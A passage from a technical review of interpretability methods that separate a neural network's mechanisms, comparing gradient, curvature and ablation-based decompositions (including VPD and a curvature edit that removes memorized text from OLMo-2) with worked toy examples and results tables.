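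Linear algebra gives good reason to favor the newer result. W_in takes 1,000 numbers as input, and 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so a part can respond to one input and only weakly to the other 99. W_out takes input from only 50 neurons, so the 100 activity patterns it receives cannot all be linearly independent, and 100 parts could not each respond to only one pattern. No ReLU follows W_out to remove the unwanted responses.

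But whether the newer method gives this answer depends on its settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues made the penalty on importance too strong, W_out also split into about one subcomponent for each function. Many importances then fell well below 1 and the weakened network no longer reproduced the output well, so one could notice the problem without knowing the answer. Still, the mechanisms of half the matrices in this network were less certain in advance than the word "known" suggests.

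### What the improvement proves

Bushnaq and colleagues changed several other things when they replaced the gradient-based score, so their method's greater robustness does not by itself show that gradients made the earlier method fragile.

| | Attribution-based | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of each part | One entry for every weight in the network | A rank-one piece of a single matrix |
| Number of active parts | Fixed on average by k | No fixed number |
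| Score | Gradient at the original weights | Importance learned through random ablation |
| Parts that learn from an example | Only those selected | Almost always all of them |
| Penalty on singular values | Yes | No |

Bushnaq and colleagues discuss all of these changes as possible reasons for the improvement. They argue that errors in gradient scores can do lasting harm, because the method then trains the wrong components to perform a function. They also blame k, the abrupt switching between selected and unselected components, and the conflict between the simplicity and faithfulness losses.

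Some of the older method's defects can probably be explained without gradients. The simplicity loss, which the newer method lacks, penalized large singular values and so may have caused the shrinkage. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the disagreement over W_out to k. The components that combined two functions nearly vanished when Braun and colleagues imposed rank 1 without changing the scoring.

The forum discussion described earlier also provides some direct evidence about the score. The developers of the older method wrote there that previous versions had scored components by removing them one at a time, and that they had not noticed much difference from gradients. If gradient errors had been the main problem, this exact ablation should have helped.

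This evidence is weak, because the trial mostly used the hand-coded network, which was hard to decompose for other reasons and has no softmax to saturate. Like gradients, removing one component at a time also fails to detect parts that back each other up, so randomly ablating many parts at once could improve on both methods. In the same discussion, the developers agreed that plain gradients would probably not be good enough for larger networks or other architectures.

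Braun and colleagues also tried penalizing the same gradient scores directly instead of selecting the top k components. In brief early tests, this did worse than top-k selection, and they do not know why.

The published comparison supports the newer method as a whole but doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from replacing the gradient. Showing that would require comparing gradient scores with joint-ablation scores while keeping the rank-one parts, k and the losses the same. Later work has nevertheless continued to use ablation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls this class of methods "ablation-based" and adds a version with adversarial ablation.

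### Finding mechanisms in the gradients themselves

Giving a method only derivatives tests more directly whether derivatives can separate mechanisms. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, did this by decomposing gradients instead of weights. They look for a set of directions in the space of all weights such that each example's gradient can be rebuilt from only a few of them.

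For each example, they measure how far the network's output is from its output on another, randomly chosen example, and take the gradient of this distance with respect to the weights. Comparing an output with itself would give a gradient of zero, as at a perfect fit. The method then works as follows:

1. Translate the gradient into one number for each candidate direction.
2. Across a batch of examples, keep only the largest 10% of these numbers and set the rest to zero.
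3. Rebuild each gradient from what is left.
4. Adjust the directions to make the rebuilt gradients closer to the originals.

Suppose only one input is on at a time in the two side-by-side chains. Every gradient is then a multiple of (2, 2, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 10, 0.1), so one of these two directions is enough to rebuild any example's gradient. If we used two mixtures of these directions instead, each example would need both. Choosing directions so that each example needs as few as possible therefore solves the earlier problem of equal eigenvalues.

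Like the eigenvectors, the directions describe sensitivity and are not components that add up to the weights. The direction for the b path can still be used to switch that path off. Moving the weights by 0.1 against it brings b₁ to zero and leaves b₂ at 9.999. Moving further makes b₁ negative and reverses the sign of the path's output, so one has to know how far to move.

Chrisman and colleagues tested the method on four toy networks. They also tried it on one block each of a small language model and an image classifier, whose mechanisms are not known in advance. The table covers the toy networks. The error is the length of the part of the gradients that the method failed to rebuild, divided by their full length.

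| Network | Expected mechanisms | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition, 5 inputs | One for each input | All 5 found | 19% |
| Weighted sums of 10 inputs, through 5 hidden units | One for each input | All 10 found | 6.4% |
| Weighted sums of 30 inputs that switch on in groups of five | One for each group | All 6 found | not given |
| Squares of 5 inputs, through 4 hidden layers | One for each input | All 5 found | 32% |

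In the toy model of superposition, the directions for each input were almost exactly parallel to the columns of W. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% error to interference when several inputs are active. The second network tests shared weights, because every input contributes to every output through the same five hidden units. Chrisman and colleagues used each direction to calculate how strongly its input should affect each output. Comparing these results with the coefficients they had used to create the task gave an R² of 0.92.

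The third network shows how much the result depends on the data. The inputs in each group of five are always on or off together, so the gradients provide no basis for separating them, and the method returned one direction for each group. Eight directions were available, and two went unused. In the interview with AXRP, Sharkey acknowledged that his own method has the same limit and can distinguish two mechanisms only if the data includes cases where they behave differently.

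The fourth network is the best test of whether a gradient remains a good guide once the weights move, because it computes a curved function through several layers. When Chrisman and colleagues moved the weights along one direction at a time, the output for the matching input changed a lot and the others changed little. Very large moves began to affect the other outputs too, but far less than the intended one. Moving along several directions together had mostly independent effects. The error was high, at 32%, because each example could use only 10% of the five directions on average, or half a direction.

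The toy experiments contradict the strong claim that derivatives cannot separate mechanisms. The method used no ablation and still found the expected groups, including some that share weights. But the four networks were small, their inputs were mostly zero, and none contained attention. Chrisman and colleagues call it "somewhat surprising" that local gradients work as well as they do. They suspect that large networks have more weights than they need, which would make the loss smooth enough for a gradient to stay informative over large changes in the weights, but warn that the loss may curve too strongly in some directions for this to hold.

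## Separating mechanisms in trained language models

Nobody knows the mechanisms of a trained language model in advance, so researchers can't check a method's results against the right answer and have to rely on indirect tests.

The most common test is reconstruction. On each input, researchers switch off every part that the method labels unneeded and check whether the output stays the same. Any correct decomposition must pass, but a useless one can pass too, because components that have nothing to do with the original network can reproduce its outputs, as researchers had noticed in toy models. The test becomes stronger when the unneeded parts may be switched off in any combination, because made-up components then interfere with one another.

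Researchers can also rerun a method with a different random start or more components to see whether it finds the same parts. If it does, the result isn't due to chance, but it could still reflect a systematic error. For example, singular value decomposition finds the same directions every time, but they are the wrong directions in the toy model of superposition.

The most direct test is to predict what changing a component will do and then change it. A successful prediction is good evidence about that component but weak evidence about the others, especially if the researchers chose an easy case.

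### Grouping predictions by their gradients

One early attempt used only gradients. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn many separate skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a sequence of numbers. To find these skills, they grouped a model's predictions instead of its weights. If two predictions use the same mechanism, they should be sensitive to the same weights, so their gradients should point in similar directions. The method has four steps:

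1. For each token and the text before it, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all the weights.
2. Scale every gradient to length 1.
3. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients.
4. Sort the predictions into a chosen number of clusters, so that gradients within a cluster are similar.

Michaud and colleagues applied this method to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights outside its embeddings (the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back). They used 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly with more than 90% probability. Loss gradients are small for such well-learned tokens, and small gradients distorted Mozer and Smolensky's scores in 1988. Scaling each gradient to length 1 avoids this problem because it keeps only the direction.

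Many of the 400 clusters followed a recognizable rule. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason. One contained predictions of many different numbers, each continuing a numerical sequence. The theory also predicted that cluster sizes, ranked from largest to smallest, should fall with a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic scales. The measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the agreement is only weak support for the theory.

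They judged the clusters by reading the examples, and did not ablate or edit anything. They also had to assume that each token depends on a single skill, which they consider unlikely. The two side-by-side chains from earlier show why this assumption matters. With a = (2, 2), b = (0.1, 10) and both inputs at 1, the gradient of the output is (2, 2, 10, 0.1). Its cosine similarity is 0.96 with the gradient of an example that uses only the b path, and 0.27 with that of one that uses only the a path. Clustering would put it with the b examples, although the a path contributes 4 of the total output of 5. If we rescale b to (1, 1), the outputs stay the same, but the similarities become 0.45 with b and 0.89 with a. The scale of the weights can therefore decide the cluster of any prediction that uses several mechanisms. Predictions that use only one path aren't affected, because their gradients stay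 at right angles to those of the other path.

### Flat directions and a Jacobian basis

Rescaling is one of many changes to a network's weights that leave its function unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this freedom to change the weights makes the network's computation hard to see in its raw weights or activations. They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that measures the freedom around a solution with a number called the local learning coefficient. The theory suggests that networks that generalize well have more of this freedom than their architecture alone provides. It applies directly only at the global minimum of the loss, so Bushnaq and colleagues propose changes that would make it usable for real networks.

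Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned part of this program into a method. They look for better directions in which to describe each layer's activations, working backwards from the last layer:

1. Record the layer's activations on a dataset, drop the directions in which they hardly vary, and rescale the rest so that they all vary equally.
2. On every example, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to these directions.
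3. Stack the Jacobians of all the examples and use the singular vectors of the resulting table as the new features, leaving out those that don't affect the next layer.

These singular vectors are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, the matrix used earlier to separate the two chains, but with derivatives now taken with respect to activations. The first step also cancels any rescaling of the units.

Bushnaq and colleagues used integrated gradients to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. They then removed the weakest connections for as long as the network still worked. They compared the results with those from principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which activations vary most, regardless of how later layers use them.

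In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the new basis had fewer connections in every layer of all five networks, and a single direction in each layer distinguished animals from vehicles. Setting this feature to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, as one would expect if the interpretation was right. In small transformers that add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 113, the basis left out more irrelevant features than principal component analysis did, but its connections across the MLP were sparser in only three of five networks.

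On GPT-2 small, the method revealed little beyond what the simpler one had. The first four features tracked a token's position in the text, and so did the first four principal components. Most other features were hard to interpret. With either basis, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, which they consider relatively large. The new basis did slightly better, but the difference was noisy. They concluded that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models.

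This failure is not clear evidence against Jacobians. A basis can't contain more features than the layer has dimensions, so the method would miss features in superposition even if the derivatives contained enough information to find them. Bushnaq and colleagues knew of this possibility and chose to test the simpler assumption.

### Sorting weights by curvature

Derivatives have had more success at the coarser task of separating memorized text from general abilities. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) did this by sorting directions in the weights according to loss curvature.

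The exact Hessian of a language model is too large to compute, so Merullo and colleagues approximate it with K-FAC, which needs only two small matrices for each weight matrix. A is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the vector of activations entering the weight matrix. G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix's outputs. They compute g using labels sampled from the model's own predictions, so K-FAC approximates the true Fisher matrix rather than the empirical one.

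Let v_j be an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ_j, and u_i an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ_i. Every pair defines a rank-1 piece, which reads the direction v_j and writes the direction u_i. The weight matrix is a sum of these pieces:

W = Σ C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

The estimated curvature along a piece is λ_i · μ_j. The method keeps pieces in descending order of curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest. If the eigenvalues are 9 and 1 for G and 4 and 1 for A, the four curvatures are 36, 9, 4 and 1. With a threshold of 80%, the method keeps the first two, which make up 90% of the total.

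Deleting the flattest directions removes memorized passages first, because curvature is averaged over many examples and each memorized example is sharp in its own direction. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 along a direction in which the others are flat, and all of them have a curvature of 1 along a shared direction. Averaged over the passages, the curvature is 0.1 along each passage's own direction and 1 along the shared one. Earlier research found that the loss is sharply curved around memorized examples, which suggests deleting the sharpest directions instead, but those studies looked at one example at a time.

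Merullo and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. In the 7-billion-weight version, they edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25, and kept 60% of the curvature. They then gave the model the beginnings of passages that it could continue word for word before the edit. The table compares their edit with two others. BalancedSubnet uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to remove. The edit by singular values deletes the directions in which a matrix has the least effect, and uses no derivatives.

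| OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited exactly | Historical quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The curvature edit greatly reduced recitation and required no training on memorized text, although the researchers needed such text to choose which layers to edit. Editing by singular values worked about as well, so this result alone doesn't show that derivatives helped.

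The other models provide better evidence. In the 1-billion-weight OLMo-2, the curvature edit left 27.7% of the quotations intact and the singular-value edit left 39.6%, at similar perplexity. Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier with random labels on 10% of its images, so it had to memorize those labels. Both edits cut the share of these images that got their memorized label from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier gave 66.5% of them their true label after the curvature edit and 58.9% after the singular-value edit. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7% after the curvature edit and to 67.8% after the singular-value edit.

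### What the edit damaged

The curvature edit raised the perplexity of the larger OLMo-2 by a fifth, and the damage was very uneven:

| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

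In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder set of mathematics questions, its score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same test barely changed. It mostly retained facts that appear often in text, such as the largest city of a country, but its accuracy on rarer ones, such as who runs a company, fell by as much as 78%.

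Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model memorized its arithmetic or computes it with directions that few other tasks use. Either would give a low average curvature. If a mechanism has a curvature of 1 when active but is active on only 1% of tokens, its average is 0.01, however vital it is on those tokens. A direction with low average curvature can therefore still be unsafe to delete.

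The score also leaves out the size of the piece. Curvature saliency would be ½ λ_i μ_j C_ij², but the method sorts by λ_i μ_j alone, which corresponds to the Hessian diagonal and has the same problems. For example, suppose the first weights of the two chains, a₁ = 2 and b₁ = 0.1, are in one matrix, with a ReLU after each hidden unit. One input is 1 while the other is 0, and each input is 1 half of the time. With squared error, G has the eigenvalues 2 and 50, because the second weights are 2 and 10, and both eigenvalues of A are 0.5. Every piece that writes to the b unit scores 25, and every piece that writes to the a unit scores 1.

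Keeping 60% of the curvature then deletes the whole a path, which contributes 4 when its input is on, and leaves the b path, which contributes 1, intact. If we first rescale b to (1, 1), the same rule deletes the b path instead. Merullo and colleagues edited ordinary trained models, where the imbalance may be much milder. They aimed to find shared directions rather than rank pieces by the effect of removing them.

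### Searching for the worst ablation

Stochastic parameter decomposition, the random-ablation method from the previous section, tests components directly but had worked only on toy models and single layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended it to a whole language model. The new method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), still splits each matrix into rank-1 subcomponents and gives each an importance between 0 and 1 on every token, but it changes how to check that the subcomponents rated unimportant are unneeded.

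Random ablation can easily miss a harmful combination when there are many subcomponents. Suppose a method labels 100 subcomponents unneeded, and each shifts an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. At full strength, these shifts cancel. If we multiply each by a random number between 0 and 1, the output typically moves by about 0.3. If we keep the 50 that push it up and remove the other 50, the output moves by 5.

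VPD searches for such combinations with gradient ascent. It computes how the error changes with each subcomponent's multiplier and moves the multipliers in the direction that increases the error, within the range that the importances allow. The multipliers work like Mozer and Smolensky's gates. Because VPD then runs the network with the chosen multipliers and measures the actual error, a misleading gradient can't make a harmless combination look harmful, though it can make the search miss a harmful one.

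The method also keeps the random ablations. It adds a penalty on subcomponents that are important too often, because a single rank-1 subcomponent can otherwise combine several unrelated functions. A larger network now predicts the importances from the activations of every layer.

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer language model they trained themselves. It has 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. Each token needed an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%.

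The table shows how well the subcomponents reproduce the model. The last column gives the fraction of its original training that the model had completed when its loss matched that of the subcomponents.

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
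| Every subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |

The difference in loss is small, but late in training even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of computation. The decomposition therefore captures most of what the model does but misses many of its finer abilities.

Adversarial ablation does more damage. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of gradient ascent, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore completely changes the output. The researchers would like more robustness but don't yet know how much is enough. They don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, because inactive parts of a network can interfere slightly and an adversary can add up many such effects, as in the example with 100 subcomponents.

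### Comparisons with transcoders

Transcoders are the main alternative to VPD for MLPs. A transcoder is a wider replacement for an MLP layer, trained to imitate it while using only a few of the transcoder's own units on each token. Because a transcoder is a new network, it can match the layer's outputs but compute them differently, whereas VPD's subcomponents are parts of the original weights.

The researchers replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. For the same number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did, under three ways of counting parts. But the comparison gave VPD an advantage, because the researchers had trained it to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer separately. When both had the same training objective, VPD was no longer clearly better. It did hold up better when trained on one objective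 and tested on another.

VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether it was given half, one, two or four times the usual number. (This count uses a different threshold from the figure of 10,000.) Transcoders, by contrast, used almost every unit they were given, and split broad features into narrower ones as they grew. VPD's stable count suggests that the model, rather than the number of subcomponents available, determines how finely VPD divides it, but it doesn't show that the four runs found the same subcomponents.

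### An edit by hand

Changing the direction that a subcomponent writes should change the model's behaviour only where that subcomponent is active. The researchers picked a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the probability of the letter "o". As predicted, the model then completed emoticons as surprised faces.

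To judge the side effects, they compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a model's weights. With only 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. LoRA's training examples came from places where the subcomponent was important, so this baseline also partly relied on the decomposition.

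The edit is good evidence that this subcomponent does what the researchers thought, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the edit as cherry-picked. The researchers chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with them, and the result may not carry over to behaviours that depend on hundreds of subcomponents.

### Gradients between components

The importances show which subcomponents a prediction needs, but not how those subcomponents affect one another. To draw these connections, the researchers went back to gradients. Let a_c be the activation of subcomponent c, which measures how strongly the current activations point in the direction that c reads, and let g_c be its importance. The attribution from an earlier subcomponent c′ to c is

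attr(c′ → c) = (∂a_c / ∂a_c′)* · a_c′ · g_c′

Apart from the importance, this is again gradient times value. The star means that the backward pass stops at every other subcomponent, so the derivative includes only direct effects. Each route has its own connections, so direct and indirect effects can't cancel as they can in attribution patching.

As the formula stands, the attributions still depend on an arbitrary scale. Doubling the vector a subcomponent reads with and halving the one it writes with leaves the subcomponent unchanged, but doubles a_c and therefore every attribution into it. The attributions can therefore be used to compare connections into the same subcomponent, but not connections into different ones.

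The paper's main example is the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Recomputing importances for this one prediction, again with random and adversarial ablation, left 150 subcomponents. The two strongest attributions to "her" followed different paths. One path uses attention in layer 3 to carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost". The other detects the verb and makes an object pronoun more likely.

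Ablations support the connections with the largest attributions. Removing the attention subcomponent with the largest attribution changes the model's top prediction to "his". In another example, the model has to close an angle bracket and gives the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Removing one of the two subcomponents with the largest attributions lowers this to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. Like the usual checks on attribution patching, these ablations test only the largest attributions.

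The researchers also built a graph for the princess sentence without random or adversarial ablation. It contained six subcomponents, almost all from the same two routes, and gave "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's. But when an adversary could switch some of the excluded subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the graph with 150 subcomponents. The six are enough to produce the answer, but not to outweigh the parts of the model that make other words more likely. A graph built with random ablation alone had 14 subcomponents and failed in the same way.

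The researchers suspect that the same problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits. The language-model circuits described above could have it too, because the tests patched everything outside the circuit at once and did not try other combinations.

The paper claims only that its attribution graphs give a basic picture of how information flows on a particular prompt. One can't compute the model's output from a graph, because it gives each connection a single number, which doesn't describe how one subcomponent's activation depends on another's. That number may also be wrong, since the paper warns that gradients through a saturated softmax will systematically underestimate the effect of ablation. Ablation doesn't rely on that gradient, so it could still keep the subcomponents at both ends of an underestimated connection in the graph, but a reader who followed the strongest connections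 might never reach them.

### Average curvature or ablation on each input

Curvature decomposition and VPD both look for directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output, but they differ in which inputs this must hold for. Braun and colleagues make this distinction between the learning coefficient and their own earlier method, parameter decomposition. The learning coefficient measures how freely the weights can change over the whole dataset, while parameter decomposition looks for directions that are free on some inputs but not on others.

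A mechanism for arithmetic is essential for computing a sum but can be removed without harm on most text. Averaging curvature over all text gives the mechanism a low score, which may explain why the OLMo-2 edit damaged arithmetic. VPD can give the same mechanism an importance of 1 in the sum and 0 elsewhere. The table compares how the two methods handle known failures of weight rankings.

| Failure | Curvature decomposition | VPD's importances |
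|---|---|---|
| Rescaling changes the ranking | Inherited, because the score omits the size of each piece | Mostly avoided, because the test compares outputs |
| Averages hide rarely used mechanisms | Inherited | Avoided, with a separate value for each token |
| Saturation hides large effects | Inherited, because the curvature is close to zero too | Avoided if the search tries a large enough ablation |
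| Parts that back each other up look unneeded | Inherited | Avoided if the search weakens them together |
| Overlapping mechanisms outnumber the dimensions | Inherited, because all the pieces are at right angles | Avoided, because subcomponents can overlap |

VPD's advantages depend on its search and on the network that predicts the importances, and the adversarial results show that these still make mistakes. VPD also takes far more computation than curvature decomposition, which needs averages over about 20 million tokens and no further training of the model. Merullo and colleagues applied curvature decomposition to a model about 100 times larger than the one VPD has decomposed. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same model, so the table's comparison is based on how they work.

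The VPD paper also proposes a use for the raw gradient. During training, each gradient could be split into parts that strengthen, weaken or alter existing subcomponents, plus a remainder that creates new ones. This might show what the model learns from a training step. This use concerns sensitivity, meaning how a small step changes the weights, so the gradient would not have to predict the effect of removing anything.
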